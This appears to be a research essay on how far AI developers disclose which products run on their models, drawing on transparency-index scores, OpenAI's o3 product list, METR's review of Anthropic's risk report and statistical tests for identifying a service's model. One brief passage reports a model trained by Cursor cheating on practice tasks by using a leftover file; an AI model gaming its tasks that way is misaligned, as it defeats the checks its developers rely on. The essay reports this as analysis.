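The developer of a closed model could in principle see a good deal of an external product, because every request passes through its API. But it may have promised not to look at the data or not to keep it. OpenAI deletes API inputs and outputs after up to 30 days unless the law requires longer, and some customers can arrange for it to keep nothing. Anthropic's rules on reading conversations slowed its search for the 2025 faults. These are good protections for users, but they mean a developer can't simply read its traffic to find out how a product behaves. Even with full access, the developer would see only what the product sends to the model, not a filter that runs afterwards on the deployer's own servers.

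The deployer, by contrast, knows its own product but may know little about how the developer made the model. Cursor could test Kimi K2.5 thoroughly without learning what Moonshot had trained it on. Deployers of other open models probably often lack this information too, since Mozilla found that none of the notable open releases it examined came with a proper account of the training data.

A deployer that trains the model further also learns things that the original developer can't. While training Composer 2.5, Cursor caught the model cheating on practice tasks. In one task, the model was asked to rewrite a feature that Cursor had deleted from a program. It found a leftover file and used it to work out part of the deleted feature. Moonshot, the original developer, would know about this only because Cursor chose to publish it.

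When a model's weights are open, its developer and deployer may have no relationship. In April 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives wrote to Anysphere and Airbnb to ask which Chinese models they used and why (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). The committees later added the delivery company DoorDash. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and House China Select Committee (2026) concluded that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use is "hard to track".

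Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models with US-based providers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a summary of the committees' report. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one, so Alibaba had no contract or invoice with Airbnb that could have told it about the assistant. A guest who asks the assistant for a refund also has no obvious way to tell that Qwen is involved.

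The committees want American companies to move away from these models, so they had some reason to stress the risks. But use is hard to track wherever a model comes from, and nobody keeps a register of every copy of Llama either. Even the committees, which have far more power than an ordinary customer, relied on briefings from the companies, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Their findings may also soon be out of date, because *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cursor may drop Chinese models over the political risk.

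### What a safety test of the model covers

Most published safety tests cover a model alone, or a model with some of its developer's safeguards. Before releasing o3, OpenAI gave outside evaluators, including the non-profit METR, early versions of the model and the final release candidates. The UK AI Security Institute also got an early version of the safeguards. In some biology and hacking tests, OpenAI compared the release candidates with "helpful-only" versions, which it had not trained to refuse.

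Such tests are useful because one model is used in many products. If o3 can explain a dangerous laboratory procedure, every product that runs on o3 has to deal with that problem. Tests of the helpful-only versions are especially informative because they suggest what a user could get if the refusals failed. But they don't set an upper limit, since a product can add search, specialist documents or further training, any of which might let the same model do more than it did in the test.

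Bad test results therefore carry over to products more reliably than good ones. A model that gives harmful advice in a test will probably do so in some products unless their makers prevent it, but one that does well in the test may still behave badly under a different system prompt, as Grok apparently did. A good test result for Kimi K2.5 would be weak evidence that Composer 2 behaves well, given how much training Cursor added. Further training can stop a model from refusing harmful requests as well as improve its code, so Composer 2 would need separate testing.

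A product can also be safer than the model it is built on. A model that answers a dangerous question in a laboratory may never receive that question in a product with a good filter. A ban based only on the model's laboratory result could be too harsh on that product, though it might be right for one that uses the same model without the filter.

Testing the finished product captures much of how it differs from the underlying model, because the tester gets the prompt, tools and filters together. But the result still covers only one channel on one date. Someone who tested Claude Code on April 15, 2026 would have missed an instruction that Anthropic added the next day and that was gone by April 21.

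## What do developers disclose about their products today?

No one can test the products built on a model without knowing which products those are. Most of the developers in the table below name at least some of their own products. But only one earned the index's point for its user figure, and none identifies the biggest products that other companies have built on its model.

The table covers the seven companies that wrote their own reports for the 2025 index, plus Anthropic, whose report the index team prepared. Stanford CRFM (2025) publishes all eight reports. The other five companies in the index (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) finished in the bottom half, so the industry as a whole probably discloses less than the table suggests. Each cell starts with the score, 1 or 0.

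| Company and model | Internal products | External products | Monthly users of internal products |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 1: Wordtune, the only one | 0: not disclosed | 0: "tens of millions", too imprecise |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | 0: mentions only Alexa+ | 0: refers to customers on its website | 0: not disclosed |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 1: Claude.ai, the API and Claude Code, unranked | 0: case studies of over 50 businesses | 0: "cannot disclose" |
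| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 0: mentions the Gemini app, withholds metrics | 1: has no access to metrics | 0: a growth rate only |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 1: seven products, unranked | 1: has no access to metrics | 1: has no access to figures |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 0: "Meta's Family of Apps" | 0: not disclosed | 0: 1 billion across all its apps |
| OpenAI, o3 | 1: Deep Research and four ChatGPT plans | 0: no response | 0: no response |
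| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 1: the Writer platform and its parts | 1: can't see such metrics | 1: about 40,000 for the platform |

The eight companies earned 10 of the 24 points. Four of those were for reporting a lack of data, including all three points earned for external products.

Companies mostly earned the point for internal products by listing all of them, so they did not have to rank them. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* lists seven products "in no particular order", and Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report* lists one, a writing assistant. Google has too many products to do this easily. It mentioned the Gemini app, linked to a page about its other AI products and withheld metrics, citing business confidentiality. A list of five products in order of popularity would probably have earned the point, and competitors would have learned little from it.

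According to Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, Amazon does not disclose which of its own services use its Nova models, but it has said publicly that its voice assistant Alexa+ runs on several models, including Nova. Alexa+ users therefore know that Nova may be answering them, but they don't know which answers come from it.

How useful a user figure is depends on what it covers. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gives 1 billion monthly users for Meta AI, the company's assistant, and Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report* gives about 40,000 for Writer's platform. Writer got the point and Meta didn't, because Meta's total covered several apps. This seems reasonable. Writer sells one platform, even if it contains more than 100 ready-made agents, whereas someone worried about Meta's assistant in one messaging app couldn't tell from the total how many people use it there.

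### When a company has no data

Google earned the point by telling the index team that it had no access to metrics about external products, while Anthropic missed it by saying it was "not able to share" how much customers' products use Claude. Google may know less than Anthropic, but it has at least some records of what its customers do, since it also told the team that over 7 million developers were building with Gemini and that usage on Vertex AI, its cloud service, had grown 40-fold.

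The scorers were inconsistent when a developer said it lacked usage data. IBM said that it knew who its clients were but had no metrics on their usage, and the scorers gave it the point for external products. When IBM gave much the same answer about its five largest enterprise users, the scorers refused the point, noting that IBM could have ranked its clients by revenue.

IBM's lack of data is partly its own choice. It sells Granite through watsonx.ai, which it owns and runs, but its terms do not let it see customers' usage data there. Amazon similarly keeps usage data from its Bedrock service away from the people who develop Nova. A bank that sends confidential text to one of these services would want such protection. Still, "we have no access" can mean that the model team has no access, while another part of the company keeps the accounts. IBM evidently knows something about usage, because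 its report also states that most watsonx.ai usage is in the United States.

Writer's points are harder to explain, because it earned four of them for questions about usage data and geography without giving any figures. One answer was "Not disclosed", and the other three were "No disclosure to company", which probably means that customers don't tell Writer what they do. The scorers noted on all four that the company "acknowledges no disclosure", but they gave zero to several of Google's and Amazon's answers with the same note. Writer must also have had some usage data, because it reported that about 75% of its usage came from enterprises and identified its five largest enterprise users, though only by type, such as "a global beauty brand".

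### Google's 480 trillion tokens

To earn the point for the *amount of usage* indicator, a developer must report the number of queries per month on each of its top five distribution channels. Google gave the index team more usage figures than any of the other seven companies but did not earn the point.

In its answer, which Stanford CRFM published in full, Google said its products were too varied for a single metric. It reported instead that its products and APIs were processing over 480 trillion tokens a month, up from 9.7 trillion in early 2024. (Tokens are the short chunks of text, often a word or part of one, that a model reads and writes.) It also said that the Gemini app had over 400 million monthly active users, and that usage had risen by 45% among people using Gemini 2.5 Pro in the app. The scorers replied that Google had not reported usage for each product and would need to use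 the same metric for all of them.

Google's figures don't show whether Gemini 2.5, the model under assessment, was used mostly through the app or by businesses on Vertex AI. The 480 trillion tokens cover Google's products and APIs together, with no separate figure for Gemini 2.5. The 400 million people used the app, which offers several models. The growth rates have no starting figures, so readers can't convert them into amounts.

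Google's objection to a common metric is also fairly weak. It named only three channels for the model: the app, Vertex AI and AI Studio (a service for developers). All three receive queries, and Google could have counted those queries to one significant figure. The better objection is that queries are a crude measure, since one might be a question about the weather and another a request to rewrite a large program. Token counts reflect that difference, and the index could reasonably accept them if a company reported them for each channel.

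The rule is fair, but it produces an unfair result here. IBM and Writer both earned this point without reporting any usage. A reader of the scores would think they had been more open about usage than Google, although Google's answer was by far the most informative of the three. A separate mark for "the developer reports that it doesn't know" would fix this without making the point easier to earn.

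### Reasons for withholding

The index includes five questions about usage data and seven about a model's products, customers and benefits. By a count of the published scores, the eight companies earned 38 of the 96 available points on these 12 questions. Wan and colleagues list usage data and impact, along with training data and computing, among the most opaque topics across all 13 companies.

Several companies gave no reason for their silence. OpenAI left 9 of the 12 questions unanswered, and Meta and Amazon mostly just stated or confirmed that they did not disclose the information. Others did explain themselves:

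- Contracts. AI21 said that confidentiality agreements stopped it naming its largest enterprise and government customers, and the scorers gave it both points. This is a good reason not to name a customer, but it wouldn't prevent AI21 from publishing total usage, which it also withheld.
- Business confidentiality. Google gave this reason for its internal products. User figures can certainly help competitors, but Google and Meta both publish very large totals when it suits them, and EU law makes some online services publish user numbers anyway. What companies seem to be guarding is the breakdown.
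- Relevance. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* records the company's comment, about external products, that "It is unclear how this relates to AI safety." One connection is that if a flaw turns up in Claude, a list of the products built on it would help show who is exposed.

Google also cited security, but for its training data, arguing that details would help attackers plant harmful material. It did not make this argument about product names or user counts, where it would have been much less convincing.

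Companies disclose more about safeguards than about usage and impact. According to Stanford CRFM, OpenAI earned only 2 of the 12 points on usage and impact, but all three for describing the protections in its own products, those it offers to outside developers, and those for enterprise customers. One reason is that these points are easier to earn. For the first two, a developer only has to describe its methods or state that it has none, not show how well they work. The descriptions are also good publicity. A company has to persuade customers that its filters and privacy controls are sound, but can sell a chatbot without publishing its market share, so it has usually written the safeguard descriptions already.

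### Business-facing and consumer-facing companies

The three highest scorers in the index, IBM, Writer and AI21, all sell mainly to businesses. Together they earned 27 of 36 points on the 12 questions about usage and impact, while Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together earned 11 of 60. The top three earned nearly half of their 27 points by stating that they lacked the data or could not share it. If no company received points for such statements, the three would have 14 of 36 and the other five 10 of 60, which narrows the gap but does not close it.

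One explanation is that business customers ask more questions before they buy. In IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, Heiko Ludwig, a researcher who manages Granite's data platforms, describes the sales pitch as "Here is how the sausage is made". This pitch suits disclosures about how a model is built, which account for much of IBM's lead, but it gives a company less reason to publish facts about its customers. A bank choosing a model may want to know what went into it, but would probably prefer that its supplier didn't publish how much the bank uses it.

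Amazon doesn't fit the pattern. Wan's team also classes it as enterprise-focused, but it earned only one of the 12 points, for explaining which channels provide usage data to its model developers. Selling to businesses may make openness more profitable, but a company evidently still has to choose to be open. Wan's team reaches a similar conclusion about the index as a whole. It also suggests that the biggest companies want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a high one. The five that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), all finished in the middle of the index.

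The categories can be misleading as well. AI21 reported that all of its licensed Jamba usage came from enterprise clients. But Jamba also powers Wordtune, which AI21 says has tens of millions of users. The 100% figure apparently leaves out Wordtune, so it describes AI21's licensing business rather than everyone who uses the model.

### Usage studies and success stories

Anthropic withheld user numbers but published a good deal about how people use Claude. It received the points for classifying queries and for geographic statistics because of its Economic Index, a recurring study of Claude usage. The study sorts usage into categories and lists the 30 countries with the largest shares of global usage and the top 20 by usage per person. None of the other seven companies published anything comparable in its index report. Writer and IBM still received the point for classifying queries because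 they reported that they lacked the data.

Shares like these can show that people rely on a model for medical questions, for example, but not how many people do, because Anthropic disclosed neither the number of queries on each channel nor the number of users. One percent of Claude's use could therefore be trivial or a major public health matter. Anthropic also chooses the categories, and outsiders can't inspect the underlying conversations. Even so, a regular study of this kind gives a better picture of a model's use than a list of five product names, and it's a pity that the index gives the two about equal credit.

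Developers say the most about other companies' products when those products make the developers look good. Google publishes over 600 examples of how customers use its products, and Anthropic publishes case studies of more than 50 businesses. One Anthropic case study covers Rori, an AI tutor from the school network Rising Academies. Anthropic reports that Rising Academies has reached over 150,000 students, many of whom use Rori in Ghana, Sierra Leone, Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda. It also reports that Rori improved learning by 0.3 standard deviations, which it equates to an extra year's progress.

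This customer story names a product, the people it serves and a measured effect, which is the sort of detail that's missing elsewhere. Six of the eight companies earned the index's point for a quantitative assessment of benefits, mostly with stories of this type. But the companies choose which stories to tell, and they are unlikely to publish one about a product that worked badly. Anthropic's and Amazon's customer stories did not earn them the point for external products, because neither company confirmed that these were its biggest customers' products.

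Researchers outside the companies have also documented products directly. The AI Agent Index, hosted at MIT, describes AI products under fixed headings, including what they can do, how users can stop them and how the developer tested them. Information about a product is often about its model instead, as in the Index's *Gemini* entry. The test results there, on topics including biological weapons, hacking and deception, are for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the safeguards are for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a separate offering. Google has said that its own staff and unnamed "external raters" look for problems in the Gemini app itself.

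The entry has "None found" for the app's memory, containment and known incidents, which means only that the researchers found no public information. The same entry mentions that Gemini can run code in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, which is a form of containment. An outside catalogue can therefore be incomplete too, but it at least starts with the product people use.

### Are companies disclosing less than before?

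The average index score fell 17 points between 2024 and 2025, but most of the questions were new and the mix of companies changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered the index in 2025, and the group averages that Wan and colleagues report imply that these four scored about 22 on average. The nine returning companies averaged about 49. The newcomers therefore account for roughly half of the drop. The rest is some mixture of harder questions, the absence of five companies that had been in the 2024 edition, and companies actually disclosing less.

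Some developers do seem to have become less open. Between 2024 and 2025, Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between 2 and 6 points each, OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. All six faced the same new questions, so the questions alone can't easily explain why Meta and Mistral fell so much further. The switch from company-written to team-written reports may have hurt Mistral, but Anthropic went through the same switch and lost only 5 points, and Meta still wrote its own report. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google released its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether the company had kept its public commitments.

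The best evidence that developers are disclosing less would be a company that now withholds a fact it once disclosed. Wan and colleagues give one clear example, from AI21. In 2024 it disclosed the computing used for training (6 × 10²³ operations), the energy (570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours) and the carbon emissions (2 to 300 tonnes). In 2025 the index assessed a newer AI21 model, and the company disclosed none of the three for it. The 2024 emissions range was so wide, though, that losing it made little difference to readers. There's no equally clear example for products, partly because the index has changed its product questions so much.

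Scoring can also push companies to disclose more. AI21, Aleph Alpha and Writer got about half their points for information they first made public in their 2024 index reports. Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024) marks the size of one model's training data, 1.2 trillion tokens, as disclosed through the index. Most of the new information companies disclosed was about data workers, computing and usage policies, so it revealed little about their products. Companies' replies to their draft scores also raised the 2025 average. But only companies that engage feel this pressure, and a much smaller share agreed to write a report in 2025 than in 2024. Harder questions may have deterred some of them.

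Some of the extra disclosure also looks like form-filling. AI21's answer on deleting personal data from its training material matches the first sentence of the index's sample answer word for word. Its answer on reporting misuse follows the sample closely, but promises a response within 72 hours instead of 48. Both answers earned points. AI21 may well do what they describe, and its public commitment has some value. But for both answers, the scorers cite only what AI21 wrote for the index and no separate policy document.

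## Can an outsider tell whether a disclosure is complete?

For many answers in the index, the scorers have little evidence besides the company's own statement. This is a bigger problem for lists than for single facts. If a developer writes that its translation app runs on its flagship model, an outsider can examine the app, test it or ask about it. But if the developer lists five products that run on the model, an outsider can't check for a sixth without knowing what else the company offers and which model each product uses, and often only the developer knows that.

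Asking for only the top five doesn't solve the problem, because to confirm that these are the five largest, a reader has to know that everything left out is smaller. Even with AI21, which named Wordtune as its only internal product, a reader has to take the company's word that there isn't a second.

Showing that a list is incomplete is much easier than showing that it is complete, because one missing product is enough. OpenAI's answer about o3 is a good test case because OpenAI often announces which model a product runs on.

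### Which products ran on o3?

OpenAI answered the question about its own products in one sentence. It wrote that o3 powered Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, and was also in ChatGPT Pro, Plus, Enterprise and Teams. The copy published by Stanford CRFM shows that the scorers gave the point because the "Response lists all internal products". OpenAI named no metric for ranking its products, but it didn't need one if the list was complete.

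But OpenAI had put two more products on versions of o3 that May. In an addendum to o3's system card, OpenAI (2025) described Codex, an agent that writes and repairs software, as running on codex-1, "a version of OpenAI o3 optimized for software engineering". A week later, in a second addendum, OpenAI (2025) announced that it was replacing the GPT-4o-based model behind Operator, an agent that uses a web browser on the user's behalf, with one based on o3. Neither addendum was hard to find, since OpenAI links to both from its page for the o3 system card, a document that its index report cites repeatedly.

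| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 16 | OpenAI launches Codex on a version of o3 |
| May 23 | OpenAI announces Operator's move to a version of o3 |
| June 3 | OpenAI opens Codex to ChatGPT Plus subscribers |
| June 10 | OpenAI posts a status notice that its index report cites |
| July 17 | OpenAI publishes the system card for ChatGPT agent |
| July–August | The index team does its first round of scoring |
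| September–December | The index team settles the scores and sends companies their reports to validate |

The June 10 citation shows that work on OpenAI's report continued after both May announcements. OpenAI could still have written the sentence about products in early May and never revisited it. But the scorers accepted that sentence months later, and OpenAI had at least two chances to correct it, when it received its draft scores and again when it received the final report.

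OpenAI could defend its answer by pointing out that codex-1 and the Operator model are not quite o3. It trained codex-1 further on real coding tasks and gave the Operator model extra safety training on when to refuse and when to ask the user for confirmation. The index's question is about products "using the model" and, unlike in earlier editions, doesn't mention derived models. But OpenAI weakened this defence by listing Deep Research, which its February 2025 launch post described as running on a version of o3 optimised for browsing and data analysis.

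A list of subscription plans tells readers very little about what the model does in the missing products, Operator and Codex. Codex can edit files and run commands, and Operator can act on websites, so a flaw in o3 could do more damage there than in an ordinary chat. OpenAI could also argue that the plans it named cover these products. VentureBeat's *OpenAI updates Operator to o3* reports that only ChatGPT Pro subscribers could use Operator, and OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) gives the date when Plus subscribers got Codex. But Deep Research also came with ChatGPT subscriptions, and OpenAI still named it separately.

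Operator also shows that one product can run on different models at the same time. OpenAI moved the version that subscribers used to o3 but left the API version on GPT-4o, so in June 2025, whether Operator ran on o3 depended on the version.

By the time the scorers accepted the list as complete, at least two OpenAI products, Codex and Operator, ran on versions of o3, but the list did not name them. OpenAI does not appear to have been hiding them, since it had published both addenda itself. It may have deserved the point, because both products were research previews and might not have been among the top five by number of users. In that case, though, the scorers gave the wrong reason, and they should have required OpenAI to name its metric. If ChatGPT counts as one product instead of four, the list had room for both Codex and Operator anyway.

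ChatGPT agent is a weaker example. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes its model as "in the same family as OpenAI o3", which might mean a version of o3 or a closely related model. The agent also came out after the period in which companies wrote their reports. OpenAI's answer is undated, so its list may have been complete when it was written.

Outsiders can see all of this only because OpenAI announced which models Codex and Operator ran on. If OpenAI had used o3 in a customer-service tool without telling anyone, an outsider could have read every OpenAI document and still believed the list was complete.

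### What searchers miss

The index team's own searches give some idea of how much a careful outsider overlooks. For the six companies that did not write reports, the team's AI agent found more than its human searchers on an average of 13 indicators per company, and less on an average of 8. Wan and colleagues give ranges of 8 to 17 indicators for what the agent added and 4 to 16 for what it missed. For Alibaba, the agent found more on 16 indicators and less on another 16.

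The human searchers knew the questions well and spent weeks searching, but they still overlooked relevant public material on about an eighth of the indicators. The agent helped most with downstream questions, where it found extra material on between 3 and 14 indicators per company. Most questions about products are downstream, so a search by people alone is probably weakest on the facts that matter here. The team combined both sets of findings, which must have made its reports more complete. But these figures only count indicators on which one search did better than the other, so they don't show how many products either search missed or what both missed.

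The agent also returned irrelevant passages, so a list of products compiled by an agent could omit real ones and include others that run on a different model.

Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the rest. An outsider can't easily tell how much of this gap comes from the limits of searching and how much from secrecy. A company with a low score on a team-written report might have disclosed more by taking part if the gap is mostly due to the limits of searching, but taking part would have changed little if the main cause is secrecy.

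The domain results suggest that the limits of searching matter a good deal for facts about how companies build models. On 59% of the upstream indicators, no company with a team-written report earned a point, while at least one company that wrote its own report did. The same was true of 22% of the downstream indicators, or about 8 of 36. A developer can earn several of the downstream points by stating that it lacks the data, as IBM and Writer did, so some of the gap between the two kinds of report has nothing to do with finding facts. A searcher is unlikely to find such a statement on a company's website unless someone has already asked for it.

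### Why agreement between scorers doesn't help

Two people independently scored each of the index's 1,300 answers and agreed on 89.4% of them. Agreement was about 85% in both earlier editions, so the scoring seems to have become more consistent, perhaps because the new indicators are more specific.

The 89.4% agreement between scorers is well above chance, which suggests that the rules are clear enough to apply. Before the companies replied to their draft scores, the average score was about 31 out of 100. Two scorers who each gave points at random to 31% of the answers would agree about 57% of the time (0.31² + 0.69²).

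But both scorers were reading the same report. If it lists five of a company's seven products and neither scorer has heard of the other two, both will give the point, and their agreement will count towards the 89.4%. The rate would be the same if every company in the index had left a product out. Adding scorers wouldn't solve this unless some of them knew about the companies from other sources.

### Estimating what nobody found

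When two searches overlap only partly, a method from wildlife research called capture-recapture can estimate how much they both missed. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they catch more and check what share of the second catch is marked.

Imagine that two people separately look for products that run on a certain model. One finds 8, the other finds 10, and 6 products are on both lists. Together they have found 8 + 10 − 6 = 12. The second searcher found 6 of the first searcher's 8, or 75%. If the second searcher finds 75% of products in general, then those 10 products are 75% of the total:

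total ≈ 8 × 10 / 6 ≈ 13

By this estimate, the searchers have missed about one product. But it assumes that the searches are independent and that all products are about equally easy to find. For AI products, both assumptions are usually wrong in a way that makes the estimate too low.

Shared sources are one reason. Suppose there are 20 products, and the developer's website lists 5 of them. Both people start with the website and find those 5. The first then finds 3 of the other 15, and the second finds 5 of the same 15. If these later searches are independent, they should have about 3 × 5 / 15 = 1 product in common. The lists again contain 8 and 10 products with 6 in common, so the estimate is again about 13, but the true total is now 20. Starting from the same website increased the overlap between the lists, and for lists of a given size, more overlap produces a lower estimate.

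Secrecy makes the estimate even less accurate. Suppose there are another 10 products whose makers have never revealed which model they use. Neither person can find them, so the lists don't change and the estimate is still 13, but the true total is now 30. More searching of public sources would not help, because capture-recapture can only estimate things that a searcher had some chance of finding.

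The estimate can also be too high. If one person reads only press releases and the other only job advertisements, their lists may overlap less than chance would predict. The overlap also shrinks if they list the same product under different names, because nobody counts it as a match. The index's searches may have been slightly affected by this problem, since people did better with long documents and the agent with facts scattered over many pages. But both worked under the same restrictions on sources, and neither had access to private information.

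Capture-recapture could still be useful to the index team, since an estimate well above the number found is a good reason to keep searching. The team would not have a good reason to stop just because the two numbers were close.

### What METR saw inside Anthropic

Someone who can examine a company's internal records doesn't have to rely on what it has published. The clearest recent comparison of what insiders and outsiders can see concerns a company's research rather than its products, but the problem is the same.

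In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that discussed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. By then, Claude wrote a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The report's public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

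METR, the non-profit evaluator that had also tested o3, read a private version along with much other internal data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain than the public one. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

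METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But the reviewers think Anthropic's report understated the acceleration, and that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

Since 1.97 is less than 2, the public statement was arguably true. It was incomplete because it left out how close the estimate was to 2 and how unsure Anthropic was about it. No outsider who read the report in August could have noticed this. Unlike in the Codex case, there was no missing item to look for, and the doubts were in a document that the public couldn't see.

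Readers still can't check METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released the same day, discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. That is a serious reason, because a detailed account of how one company uses AI to speed up its research would be valuable to its competitors, and people who worry about the speed of AI progress may not want it to spread either.

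As a result, readers now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement, because METR has less to gain from reassuring investors and customers. METR also had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are, although METR warns that some of the redacted material is hard to describe without giving it away.

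METR couldn't settle everything either, even with access. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain about how to combine it. A product list should be easier to assess, because whether a service sends requests to o3 is a matter of record, while the speed of research is partly a matter of judgement.

### Making omissions easier to catch

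The easiest remedy is a signed statement of completeness. A named executive would declare that, on a given date, a list included every product that used the model or any model trained from it, apart from stated exceptions. To sign one for o3, OpenAI would have had to decide whether codex-1 counted. The statement would also give outsiders a definite claim to disprove. OpenAI never said in its answer that its list was complete; the scorers inferred that it was.

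There is a precedent in safety testing. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. METR still relied on OpenAI's honesty, but a wrong answer to a specific question is riskier for a developer than vagueness or silence. The value of a signed statement depends on the penalty for a false one and on whether the signer can know the answer. An executive at AI21 could probably list from memory every product that uses Jamba, while one at Google would have to ask many teams for a similar list.

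A developer can also say what it has left out and why. In the 2025 index, Amazon acknowledged that it does not publicly disclose the information for 33 of the 100 indicators, and Google did so for 30. Anthropic used the same sentence 27 times, saying the information was proprietary and withheld "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google's reasons were sometimes specific to the question, which gives a critic much more to dispute than Anthropic's stock sentence does. Still, either is better than OpenAI's blank responses, which could mean that the company refused, forgot or didn't know.

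Giving reasons for omissions works well when a company skips a whole question, but badly when it answers only part of one. Nothing in OpenAI's sentence about o3 suggests that anything is missing, so nobody would think to ask for a reason. METR's practice with redactions is a better model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a short statement that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to the conclusions. A developer could write a similar statement about its own omissions, but it would be much less convincing than one from an outsider who had seen the omitted information.

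If deployers had to report in a register which model each of their products ran on, the public would no longer depend on what developers know about their customers. This would help most with open models. Alibaba had no contract with Airbnb through which it could have learned about Airbnb's assistant, but Airbnb knew it was using Qwen. A register would also make capture-recapture more reliable, because developers and deployers know different things and their lists wouldn't both start from the same website.

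Registers would do little for products like Codex, because OpenAI is both developer and deployer, and a company that left a product out of its disclosures could also leave it off the register. Some deployers would also fail to file, and the smallest would be the hardest to pursue. A company that buys AI features from a supplier may not know which model they use. A register limited to sensitive uses, such as medicine or policing, would be more manageable and would probably catch the most important omissions, though companies would argue about what counts as sensitive.

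Audits with access to a developer's systems come closest to testing completeness directly. To find out whether a company has left something out of its accounts, financial auditors start with invoices and delivery records and check that each one appears in the accounts. Someone auditing an AI developer could similarly use the developer's servers to identify every service that sends requests to o3 or to a model trained from it, then check that each one is on the published list. This would have turned up Codex and Operator quickly. It would also find models used inside the company, which the index's product questions don't cover, but not copies of open weights on other people's machines.

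An audit covers only the question the auditor agrees to answer. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and Anthropic planned changes to the public version in response. But the report relied partly on non-public evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assessed whether the argument held up, but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep that evidence out of the public version or whether readers had been told enough.

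The terms on which outside reviewers get access matter as much as the access itself. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they saw only Anthropic's internal report and that the company could redact any part of their review or veto it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the changes that followed its feedback were minor. METR expects different terms in future. But as long as a company holds a veto, readers see only the reviews it allows and can't tell whether it blocked others.

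## Can testing show which model a product runs?

A product's answers contain evidence about the model it runs, and researchers have found ways to use them to test a claim such as "this service runs Llama 3". A company can veto an outside review, but it can't easily block this kind of test, because its customers can ask the product questions.

Asking a service which model it runs is an obvious but poor test. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models could usually name their family or developer but almost never their size or precision. A hidden instruction to claim to be Llama also made other models much worse at identifying themselves.

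### A two-sample test

Testers usually compare the service with a trusted copy of the model. For an open model, this can be the developer's published weights, running on the tester's own machine. Testers can't rely on the two giving identical answers, because small differences in hardware and software change the text. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services at settings meant to remove all randomness, and the outputs never exactly matched those of their own copy.

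A tester can send the same prompts many times to the product and to the model it is being compared with, measure how far apart the two sets of answers are, and calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the tester asks it 100 times on each side. The trusted copy answers A 60 times and the service answers A 40 times. Half of all 200 answers are A, so if the two behaved identically we would expect about 50 As and 50 Bs from each. The chi-square statistic takes each of the four counts, squares its distance from 50, divides by 50 and adds up the results:

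(60 − 50)²/50 + (40 − 50)²/50 + (40 − 50)²/50 + (60 − 50)²/50 = 8

If the two really gave A equally often, a value of 8 or more would turn up in only about 0.5% of such tests (p ≈ 0.005). Readers can check this without a formula by writing the 200 answers on cards, shuffling them and dealing two piles of 100. The piles will differ by 20 or more As in fewer than one deal in a hundred.

This is strong evidence that the service and the trusted copy answer the question differently, but it doesn't mean the provider is 99.5% likely to be cheating. The service might be running another model, or it might be running the right one at lower precision, with a hidden system prompt, or at a different temperature (the setting that controls how random the answers are).

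A high p-value doesn't prove that the models are the same either. Two different models may agree on this question, or the tester may have too few answers to detect a difference. If the true shares of A were 52% and 48%, the tester would need about 2,450 answers from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. Small differences matter because running a model at lower precision often changes its answers only slightly.

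### Model Equality Testing

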